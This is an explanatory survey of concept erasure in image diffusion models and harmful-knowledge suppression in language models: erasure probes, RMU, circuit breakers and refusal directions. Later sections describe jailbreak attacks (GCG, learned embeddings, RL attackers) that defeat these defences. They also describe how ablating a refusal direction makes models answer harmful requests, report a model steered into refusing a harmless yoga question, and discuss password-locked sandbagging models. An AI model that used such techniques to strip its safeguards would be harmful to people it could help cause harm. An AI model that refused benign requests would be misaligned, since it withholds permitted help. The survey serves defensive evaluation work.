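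An edited text encoder is still worth including for people who use the model as supplied. It can stop prompts from producing the erased concept where the denoiser edit alone did not, as HiRM did when added to EraseAnything on FLUX. But combined edits can do more damage to other concepts, so the developer should measure both suppression and this damage on the combined model, even if each edit passed its own tests. An image classifier that runs by default also protects users who don't want to see such content.

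None of this stops deliberate relearning. Leaving the concept out of the original training data makes relearning harder because there is less to recover, but it doesn't prevent a user from teaching the model something new. If a few determined users could do serious harm with the concept, it is safer to keep the weights on a server.

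## Testing whether a concept is gone

If a model no longer draws a zebra when prompted with "zebra", the edit may have removed its ability to draw zebras or only the link between the word and that ability. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls these outcomes destruction and avoidance, and proposes a series of tests, or probes, to tell them apart.

### Avoidance and destruction

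With guidance scale $s$, generation for a prompt $c$ favours images $x$ with a high value of

$$P(x)\,P(c\mid x)^{s},$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the model is to produce the image without a prompt and $P(c\mid x)$ is how well the image fits the prompt. The distinction corresponds roughly to which factor an edit changes. Avoidance changes $P(c\mid x)$. The word "zebra" stops leading to zebras, but pictures of zebras stay as likely as before and another input may reach them. Destruction lowers $P(x)$ for the zebra pictures themselves. The word still pulls towards zebras, and generation ends at the nearest pictures that remain likely, perhaps horses.

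A single output can't show whether a concept is gone. If a model responds to the concept's name with a coherent picture of something else, the concept may still remain, because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a diffusion model also draws something coherent when the prompt is a random string of letters.

The experiments tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painters' styles as the concepts to erase. Two of the methods, gradient ascent and Task Vector, are new here. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that the denoiser gets worse at removing noise from pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. The table shows the percentage of the time that a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy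 on concepts that the edit should have left alone.

| Method | Object's name | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
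| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

### Searching for an input that works

All seven methods succeed when tested only with the object's name, but their results differ widely when tested with learned embeddings. Recognition of the object rises from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but only from 0.0% to 6.3% for STEREO. Testing with one attack isn't enough, since UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds against RECE in only 7.2% of cases, but a learned embedding succeeds in 58.2%.

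The methods that best resist attack also do the most damage to other concepts. STEREO's accuracy on other concepts is 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE and about 78% for the unedited model. A model that draws everything badly will resist every attack, so this damage could explain some of the resistance. With a learned embedding, UCE draws the erased object about 95% as often as it draws other concepts correctly (71.2 divided by 75.0). The ratio is 12% for STEREO and 1% for gradient ascent, so general damage accounts for only a small part of the difference in resistance.

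### Supplying part of the picture

In an inpainting test, the erased model has to fill in a square cut from the middle of a picture of the concept. Lu and colleagues found that a model erased with Task Vector, which had resisted attacks that used learned embeddings, still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

The classifier scores for this probe are nearly useless, because the classifier saw the whole picture and the hole covers only 19% of it. The classifier can often recognise a church from its roof and walls, whatever the model paints in the hole. The unedited model scored 77.7%, and the edited ones scored between 61.7% and 69.1%. Filling the hole with plain grey would have shown how much of each score comes from the rest of the picture.

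CLIP scores for the filled area alone are more informative. They fell from 29.5 for the unedited model to 26.9 for UCE and 22.7 for STEREO. The scores don't fully match the two categories, though, since ESD-u (23.9) did better than gradient ascent (24.8).

In the completion probe, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model runs the rest. For STEREO, the rate at which the erased concept reappears rises from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10. STEREO's good result on learned embeddings partly reflects its training against them, whereas a partially denoised image is a different kind of input.

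The original model may already have settled much of the picture by the tenth step, so it is unclear how much the erased model contributes. A model erased by gradient ascent completed the object in only 3.2% of cases while still drawing about half of the other concepts correctly, which shows that a working denoiser doesn't always finish a half-made parachute. But gradient ascent trains the denoiser to do badly on such pictures, so the model may be spoiling them while retaining the concept. Like the inversion studies, this one lacks a comparison with a model that never learned the concept.

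### Adding noise

The noise probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step. An edit based on avoidance only steers generation away from the concept, so the added noise may push generation back toward it. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that the concept then has a positive probability of appearing. However, the proof assumes that the erased model still carries a weak signal of the concept, which is what the probe is meant to test, and a positive probability can be far too small to matter.

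The probe generated 24 images per prompt with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP score for the concept. Repeated tries alone could produce much of the result. ESD-u draws the erased object in 1.0% of ordinary images. If tries were independent and CLIP always selected an image showing the object when there was one, the best of 24 ordinary images would show it 21% of the time, not far below the probe's 27.7%. For UCE the same calculation gives 66%, well above the probe's 21.9%. Both calculations overestimate the effect of repeated tries, because erasure failures tend to cluster on particular objects, but the best of 24 ordinary images is still the right comparison for this probe.

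A side result, more relevant to everyday testing, is that a developer who tests with one sampler can miss failures that users will see with another. With a deterministic sampler, the erased models almost never generated the concept when prompted with its name. With two standard samplers that add some noise at every step, models erased with ESD and UCE generated it between 13% and 21% of the time.

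The probe brought back a church where both input searches had failed with the same prompt and seed. Lu and colleagues conclude that learned embeddings are the strongest single test overall, but that other probes catch cases that test misses.

### Watching the concept disappear

For the last probe, Lu and colleagues generated 25 images per concept at increasing edit strengths and measured how far the average CLIP embedding had moved from the original model's. The distance grew steadily with gradient ascent and Task Vector, and the images settled on one consistent replacement. With ESD, the distance levelled off and the replacements varied, much like images generated without a prompt.

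This is what the two categories predict, but it is weak evidence about any single model. An edit that redirects "zebra" to "horse" also gives a consistent replacement, even if it changes only the response to the word. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce consistent replacements too, and that some methods, including STEREO and Task Vector, fit one category on some probes and the other on the rest. The categories are more useful for describing the result of a particular test than for labelling a method.

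### Benchmarks beyond text prompts

Many benchmarks test models only with text prompts. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (Moon and colleagues, 2025) among them and describes it as using concept-specific classifiers to score images generated from a fixed set of prompts. Such a benchmark can compare many methods on equal terms, but it can't detect an erased concept that only other inputs bring back.

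In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) also tested erasure with learned embeddings and inverted latents, which are starting noise recovered from a picture. They erased ten everyday categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three methods, and used 150 images per category. The table gives the share of images in which the object detector GroundingDINO found the erased object.

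| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly noisy pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent inverted in the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
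| Latent inverted in the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, resists them as well as it resists the plain name. It also resists embeddings an attacker prepared on the public model, but fails more than half the time once the attacker can use the erased model itself. These results are averages, and some concepts are erased much less reliably than others. When prompted with the plain name, Receler still produced cars in 51% of images and birds in 3%.

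The rates for inverted latents look the most alarming but are the least informative. Weng and colleagues note that an inverted latent preserves information about the concept, but they did not run a control like that of Xiang and colleagues, who recovered recognisable pictures even from a denoiser with random weights. UCE edits the response to particular words and probably leaves the response to an empty prompt almost unchanged, which would explain why its rates in the last two rows are nearly equal.

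The benchmark comes with a proposed fix, IRECE, which runs during generation. At one chosen step it uses cross-attention to find the region $M$ of the latent $x_t$ that responds to the concept's name, and replaces that region with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$x_t^*=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi .$$

Denoising then continues as usual. For latents inverted in the erased model, IRECE cut the detection rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54% for UCE. The only evidence that the rest of the image survives is example pictures. Anyone who can invert a picture in the erased model also has its weights, so they can leave IRECE out. The defence makes more sense for a hosted editing service, where users upload pictures and the company runs the code.

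### Erasure built to pass an audit

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* uses a test that Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2024 and tries to build an erasure method that passes it. The original model first generates an image of the concept. The auditor adds noise to the image, up to 60% of the maximum step, and the erased model removes the noise with an empty prompt. The score is a classifier's confidence that the resulting image still shows the concept.

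The method, AVCE, works in three stages. It searches for embeddings that lie far from the concept's own but lead to the same noise predictions, and condenses them into one vector. Next it edits the cross-attention matrices at that vector with a closed-form solution similar to UCE's. It also edits the self-attention matrices, which most other methods leave alone:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W\,(I+\kappa\Sigma)^{-1}.$$

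Here $\Sigma$ is built from the visual features at the locations where the concept appears, and $\kappa$ sets the strength. For a single concept whose feature vector has length 1, $\kappa=1$ halves the response along that vector and leaves the response at right angles to it unchanged. The last stage fine-tunes both kinds of layer.

There is a reasonable case for editing self-attention. The cross-attention matrices that many methods edit hold only 2.2% of the denoiser's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Xiang and colleagues had found that editing them alone didn't stop inversion. The table shows results for ten objects erased together from SDXL, with Ring-A-Bell as the attack.

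| Method | Object recognised from its name | Attack success | Audit confidence | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 99.2% | – | 31.6 | 11.9 |
| ESD | 77.8% | 84.7% | 0.85 | 31.5 | 13.9 |
| MACE | 64.3% | 78.5% | 0.74 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| STEREO | 72.2% | 68.2% | 0.62 | 30.7 | 15.0 |
| UCE | 0% | – | – | 22.3 | 37.4 |
| AVCE | 8.2% | 14.5% | 0.18 | 30.6 | 14.9 |

AVCE's lead is large, but the competing methods had failed before any attack began. After erasure with ESD, the objects' plain names still produced them in 78% of images, and against STEREO, Ring-A-Bell recovered the objects slightly less often than their plain names did. These figures are therefore not evidence that the audit can uncover concepts that robust methods have hidden. The competing methods were mostly developed on smaller models and may have needed different settings to erase ten objects from SDXL.

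The audit has problems. AVCE's fine-tuning uses signals modelled on the audit, so its good audit score is not independent evidence of erasure. Deng and colleagues average the audit over six guidance scales, but with an empty prompt the two predictions that guidance compares are the same, so under the standard formula the scale has no effect. They also report a second score, the similarity between the audited output and the original picture of the concept. They treat a high value as a sign of successful erasure, but by their definition it should indicate failure. AVCE scores 0.82 on this measure and the others at most 0.26. Until someone resolves this contradiction, only the classifier's confidence is usable.

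Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one audit and three prompt attacks, and did not test relearning or attacks adapted to AVCE. "Verifiable" in the method's name therefore means only that it did well on a particular test.

### Finding out which concept someone erased

A publisher may keep its list of erased concepts secret, for example because it names people who asked for removal. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edited weights can reveal the list. Its method, TRACER, generates no images but needs the original weights, the edited weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts.

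The earlier two-dimensional UCE example shows why this works. UCE redirected "zebra" to "horse" while preserving "donkey", which changed the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.75\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a word with a unit-length embedding $x$, the share of the edit $\Delta W$ that lies along $x$ is $\|\Delta W x\|^2$ divided by the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta W$. The share is 64% for "zebra", 36% for "horse", 8% for "okapi" and 0% for "donkey". Ranking the vocabulary by this share puts the erased concept at the top.

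TRACER combines such evidence from all the changed matrices and first removes components that most words have in common. It picks the word that explains the most, then the word that explains the most of what remains, and so on. TRACER stops when the leading candidate suddenly no longer stands out from the rest, and this stopping point also gives the number of erased concepts.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects in 94% to 100% of edited models, depending on the method and the number of objects, usually from a list of 1,000 names. The twelve erasure methods included STEREO and AdvUnlearn. Comparing images from before and after the edit was much less accurate. For five objects erased with ESD, it found 16% of them, even when given the number of erased objects. The paper's tables differ on TRACER's result for five objects erased with ESD (94% in one, 100%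 in another), but this doesn't affect the main result.

TRACER lets outsiders quickly check a publisher's claim about what it erased. It can't show whether the erasure worked, because a model with a large edit along "zebra" may still be able to generate zebras in other ways. It would presumably also work less well if the publisher had fine-tuned the model for other purposes, since the weight difference would then mix several changes. If the edited weights are public, a secret list of erased concepts is unlikely to stay secret, as with the safety checker's hidden words.

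### How a measured rate can mislead

The detector that guides a search shouldn't also score it, because the search selects images that the detector scores highly. The noise probe selects the image with the highest CLIP score. In one comparison, Lu and colleagues report that this raised UCE's CLIP score to 30.7, from 26.8 with an ordinary random sampler, which is close to the 31.2 that UCE gets for concepts it still draws normally. But the classifier, which had no part in the selection, recognised the object in only 22% of the images, up from 17%.

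Results depend just as much on what the detector counts as nudity. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* lists 694 exposed body parts in unedited SDXL's images for the I2P prompts, but 341 of them are armpits and bellies. Only 200 of the 694 would count under the narrower definition of nudity used in the paper's attack tests. A detector with a lower confidence threshold also finds more nudity in the same images. Two papers' rates are comparable only if they used the same labels, threshold and number of images per prompt.

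Testing with published attack prompts can also make a new defence look stronger than it is, because nobody optimised those prompts against it. The developer can also unintentionally tune the defence to a familiar collection of prompts.

A score of 0% can also mean that the model no longer works. UCE scored 0% in the SDXL test, but its FID was 37.4, more than three times the unedited model's. Deng and colleagues rightly call that model collapsed and leave out its attack results. Less extreme damage is easier to overlook, so a tester should look at the images that count as successful suppression and count how many are coherent.

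Small samples make a defence look safer than the evidence allows. Suppose 200 attempts produce no zebra. If the true rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.5\%,$$

so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has a 78% chance of at least one zebra. If the detector misses one zebra in five, the limit rises to about 1.9%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. And 200 images from ten prompts are not 200 independent attempts, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again. They say a lot about those ten prompts and much less about an eleventh.

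### An order for the tests

The cheap tests come first here, because a failure in one of them can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Write down the claim before generating anything: the concept, what an attacker can reach, and the highest failure rate that would be acceptable. Fix the detector, its threshold, the number of images per prompt and the sample size that the failure rate requires.
2. Run the detector on pictures known to contain the concept and on pictures known not to, including close neighbours such as horses. Check some of its decisions by eye, and run every later test on the unedited model as well.
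3. Measure what the edit did to everything else. Use ordinary captions, close relatives of the concept and things the original model already drew poorly. If the model fails here, fix the edit first.
4. Prompt the model with the concept's name, synonyms, indirect descriptions and other languages. Use many seeds and at least two samplers, one of them random.
5. Search for disguised prompts against the model with all its defences switched on. Score the results with a detector that played no part in the search, and give plain paraphrases the same number of tries for comparison.
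6. If users can supply embeddings or pictures, or will have the weights, test learned embeddings next, then completion and inversion. For the last two, run the same test on a model that never learned the concept, or at least on one with random weights, to see how much the input supplies.
7. If the weights will be public, fine-tune the model on harmless pictures and then on pictures of the concept. Record how many steps it takes for the concept to return, and compare this with how long a similar model takes to learn something new.
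8. Report successes and attempts for each concept, with the upper limit that the sample allows, and give the worst concept as well as the average. Repeat the tests after every later change to the weights, the text encoder or the filters.

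## Suppressing harmful representations in language models

A language model also works on vectors. It turns each token into an embedding, each layer adds to that vector, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The vectors inside the network, called activations, contain information about the text so far, including whether it concerns something harmful. A defender can therefore project a concept out of the activations, much as SAFREE does with prompt embeddings, or train the model so that activations that represent harmful content no longer lead to a useful answer.

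### LEACE and linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, defines exactly what a linear edit can achieve. Suppose each text has an activation $x$ and a label, harmful or harmless. The activations are linearly guarded if no predictor of the form $b+Wx$ can achieve a lower average loss on the labels than a predictor that ignores $x$ and always gives the same answer. This has to hold for every loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the usual cross-entropy. The paper proves that it holds exactly when the two classes have the same mean:

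$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{harmful}]=\mathbb{E}[x\mid\text{harmless}].$$

One half of the proof starts from the fact that, with a convex loss, a class's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's mean activation. So if the classes have equal means, the predictor does no better than it would if every text had the same activation.

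LEACE is the smallest edit that makes the means equal. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix, its formula reduces to

$$x'=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations. The edit subtracts a multiple of $\delta$, as an ordinary projection would, but it estimates that multiple differently. For example, let $\mu=0$ and $\delta=(1,1)$, and let the two coordinates be uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4. LEACE then subtracts $0.8x_1+0.2x_2$ copies of $\delta$, while an orthogonal projection subtracts $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$. For a text at $(0,2)$, LEACE gives $(-0.4,1.6)$ and the projection gives $(-1,1)$. The second coordinate varies a lot anyway, so a high value there is weak evidence of the concept, and LEACE changes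 the text less.

A concept can still be easy to detect when harmful and harmless texts have equal mean activations. Suppose that after the edit one coordinate is 0 for every harmless text, 1 for three quarters of the harmful texts and −3 for the rest. Both means are 0, so no linear predictor can reduce its loss by using this coordinate. But a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the value differs from 0 identifies every harmful text. Ranking texts by the raw value also puts a harmful text above a harmless one 75% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about ranking and notes that other erasure methods aim for full independence between the activations and the concept.

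The layers after the edit are nonlinear, so they may use information that a linear predictor can't. *LEACE* reduces this risk by applying the edit at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. The paper tests the method on parts of speech and gender bias, not harmful content. Like TEA's bound for image models, *LEACE*'s guarantee covers only the kinds of text the defender used.

### RMU

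Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted a model to lose hazardous knowledge, so that even an attacker who got past its refusals would learn nothing useful. They wrote 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that approximate such knowledge. Their training method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), aims to lower a model's score on these questions without training on them. It draws one random unit vector $u$ at the start and keeps it fixed. It then alternates between hazardous and ordinary text and minimises

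$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\big\|h(t)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big\|h(t)-h^*(t)\big\|^2,$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer and $h^*(t)$ is the original model's activation. The first term pushes every token of a hazardous text towards the same long vector $c\,u$, which later layers can't process properly. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

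The hazardous texts were biology papers and documents from GitHub, and the ordinary ones came from Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy before and after training. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, and guessing gives 25% on all three tests.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
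| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

MMLU accuracy fell only slightly overall and held up on college biology, but it fell sharply on subjects related to the unlearned material, such as introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

Li and colleagues offered two signs that RMU had removed the knowledge. First, linear classifiers trained on the edited model's activations answered the questions only slightly better than chance, though, as with LEACE, a nonlinear classifier might still do better. Second, the edited model resisted GCG, a gradient-based search for token strings that make a model answer. GCG extracted the answers to two questions from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish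 at 2,500 steps. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) explains this by showing that RMU makes the gradients uninformative, which hinders gradient-based search but doesn't show that the knowledge is missing. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it removes it.

### Circuit breakers

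Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, built on RMU but aimed to stop harmful answers in general. Their main method, representation rerouting, replaces the random target. It trains a small adapter so that activations on harmful text end up at right angles to the original model's:

$$L=c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\cos(h(x_s),h^*(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\big\|h(x_r)-h^*(x_r)\big\|.$$

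Here $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text whose activations should stay the same. The maximum stops training from pushing the cosine below zero. During training, $c_s$ falls from a chosen value to half that value, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same level. Zou and colleagues found this target easier to use than RMU's, which needs careful tuning of the vector's length.

A model that already refuses harmful requests would refuse those in the training text, so its activations would not be those of harmful writing. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from many examples and kept only the harmful answer. The other set of training text contained ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound harmful and, for Llama 3, extra refusals.

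They argued that the defence doesn't depend on how an attacker phrases the request, because every successful attack has to make the model write harmful text. An attacker also has to keep control for the whole answer, and the defence has another chance to interrupt it at each new token. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With adversarial training | With rerouting | Llama 3 8B | With rerouting |
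|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker starts the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Learned embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The adversarially trained model did slightly better than the rerouted one against a multilingual attack and against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but it complied at least twice as often in the other eight tests. It also scored lower for conversation quality, at 6.00 compared with 7.60 for the original Mistral model and 7.53 for the rerouted one.

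The loss doesn't require the model to lose any information, though. In two dimensions, rotating the activation $(3,4)$ by 90 degrees gives $(4,-3)$, whose cosine similarity with the original is zero. If training rotated all harmful activations this way, the first term would be zero, yet rotating them back would recover the originals. Rerouting works because later layers can't use the rotated activations, so it may leave the underlying knowledge in place.

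### How both methods have held up

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on 65 models, using five input attacks and six that tamper with the model itself. Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers, got the best overall score, ahead of RMU. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which proposes filtering hazardous text out of the training data, used circuit breakers as a baseline because of their reputation for resisting tampering.

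Attacks designed for circuit breakers have nevertheless defeated them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, the benchmark Zou and colleagues used. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a study by Schwinn and Geisler that also reached 100% against both released models, using a modified version of the learned-embedding attack in the table above. The original rates of 15.7% and 9.6% therefore reflected the strength of the unmodified attack more than the limits of the defence.

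*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives some evidence that rerouting can leave an ability intact. It used models that answer well only if the prompt contains a password, and rerouted their activations on prompts without it. Fine-tuning and several fixed edits to the activations then recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. With the password, however, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the original, and removing the adapter restored the ordinary password lock. The paper calls the ability "gated, not destroyed", which fits this setup almost by design, since the rerouting never targeted answers given with the password. But the result also shows that failing to recover an ability is not evidence that it is gone.

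RMU has performed worse. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that one word from the hazardous texts can disrupt the answer to a harmless question. The word acts like an unintended backdoor trigger. This makes sense because RMU pushes the representation of every token in a hazardous text, including the ordinary ones, to the same place.

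Stronger settings also damage abilities the model should keep. In an arithmetic test from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), one RMU setting cut accuracy on the problems to forget from 87% to 23%, but accuracy on the other problems also fell, from 88% to 76%. A stronger setting cut accuracy to 3.5% on the problems to forget and to 52% on the others.

RMU's changes are also easy to reverse with further training, as happens with erased image models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to RMU's training signal acting largely along the few principal directions that account for most of the variation in activations. The paper's variant projects activations onto the remaining, minor directions before computing RMU's loss, so that the text-dependent part of the signal can't act along the principal ones.

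Other proposals are more selective about what they change. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) removes only the statistical dependence between an activation and the token that follows it. The paper proves that a constant multiple of RMU's loss is an upper bound on a measure of this dependence. Moving every activation to one point would therefore remove the dependence, but it would also remove everything else the activations encoded.

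*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one associated with truthfulness, and the model still unlearned the hazardous material while scoring higher on a test of truthful answers. The choice of target thus affects behaviour beyond the unlearned material, as the choice of anchor does in an image model.

A company that hosts its model can redirect activations as the model runs instead of changing the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tests this on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. This is about as good as RMU's original result on that model. The researchers chose the layer and the strength of the redirection by trying many combinations. If they scored these combinations on the same questions, the result would somewhat overstate how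 well the method works.

### Refusal as a direction

Most chat models rely instead on training to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that refusal is itself easy to erase. In each of 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, a single direction largely controls refusal. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

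The evidence is strong because removing the direction reduces refusals, adding it causes them, and the model largely keeps its general abilities. On HarmBench, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 7% of requests before the removal and 79% after it. Llama-2 7B went from 0% to 23% with its standard safety instructions in place, and reached 80% without them. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by at most 1.4 points, but truthfulness scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues caution that the finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models, and that the direction might represent something like danger instead of refusal.

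This direction also helps explain why some disguised prompts work. In one small model, a token string that got past the refusals reduced activity along the direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length did not. The result comes from only one such string on one model.

Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradient-based search to find cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as those for safety reasons and those for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but removing a direction left several components of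 refusal in place. The paper suggests that the kinds of refusal share a core, and that further features mainly affect how the model phrases the refusal.

These results show that refusal is not one-dimensional, but they give little reason to think that open-weight models are safer. Removing a single direction in the original experiment disabled most refusals, even with any other components left in place. Anyone proposing a defence would need to show that the remaining components can sustain refusal on their own.

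Language models represent harm separately from refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Zhao and colleagues showed that a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. A defender hosting the model could look for that signal and restore the refusal.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a defence of this kind on Falcon-Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. A linear classifier checks the activations once per prompt, and if it detects harm, the system strengthens the refusal direction for the whole answer. On 100 prompts with GCG strings, the attack success rate fell from 22% to 6%. But *Revisiting JBShield* recounts that inputs optimised to produce harmless-looking activations have defeated even the strongest defences that read activations.

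### What carries over from image models

Much of what has been learned from image models also applies to language models. Removing a language model's knowledge of biological weapons also damages its knowledge of virology, just as erasing zebras from an image model makes its horses worse. A defence can withstand known attacks and still fail against one designed for it. Starting a harmful answer and letting the language model continue it is similar to testing an image model by having it finish a partly generated picture of an erased concept.

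Unlike text-to-image models, language models have no separate text encoder that users can replace. The network that represents the request also generates the answer, so an edit like RMU's is harder to bypass than an edit to CLIP. This helps only if the unedited model isn't also public.

The larger difference is in what counts as harmful. A picture shows its content all at once, and a nude figure can be unwanted even if it is inaccurate. Harmful instructions extend over many tokens, most of them harmless individually, and draw on facts that also have legitimate uses, so the knowledge is harder to isolate. But instructions have to be correct to work, which gives the defender an advantage. If a task needs 20 facts and the model recalls each with 80% probability, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right only about 1% of the time. An attacker who can look up the missing facts gets around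 this.

It also makes testing harder, since no detector like NudeNet can check whether instructions would work. Multiple-choice questions are a convenient substitute, but their scores include lucky guesses. If Zephyr guesses at random on questions it can't answer, its 31.2% on biosecurity after RMU means that it can answer about 8% of them, compared with 52% before. Multiple-choice questions also test only a single token, while rerouting is meant to disrupt longer answers. Testers should therefore measure both multiple-choice accuracy and the correctness of full written answers.
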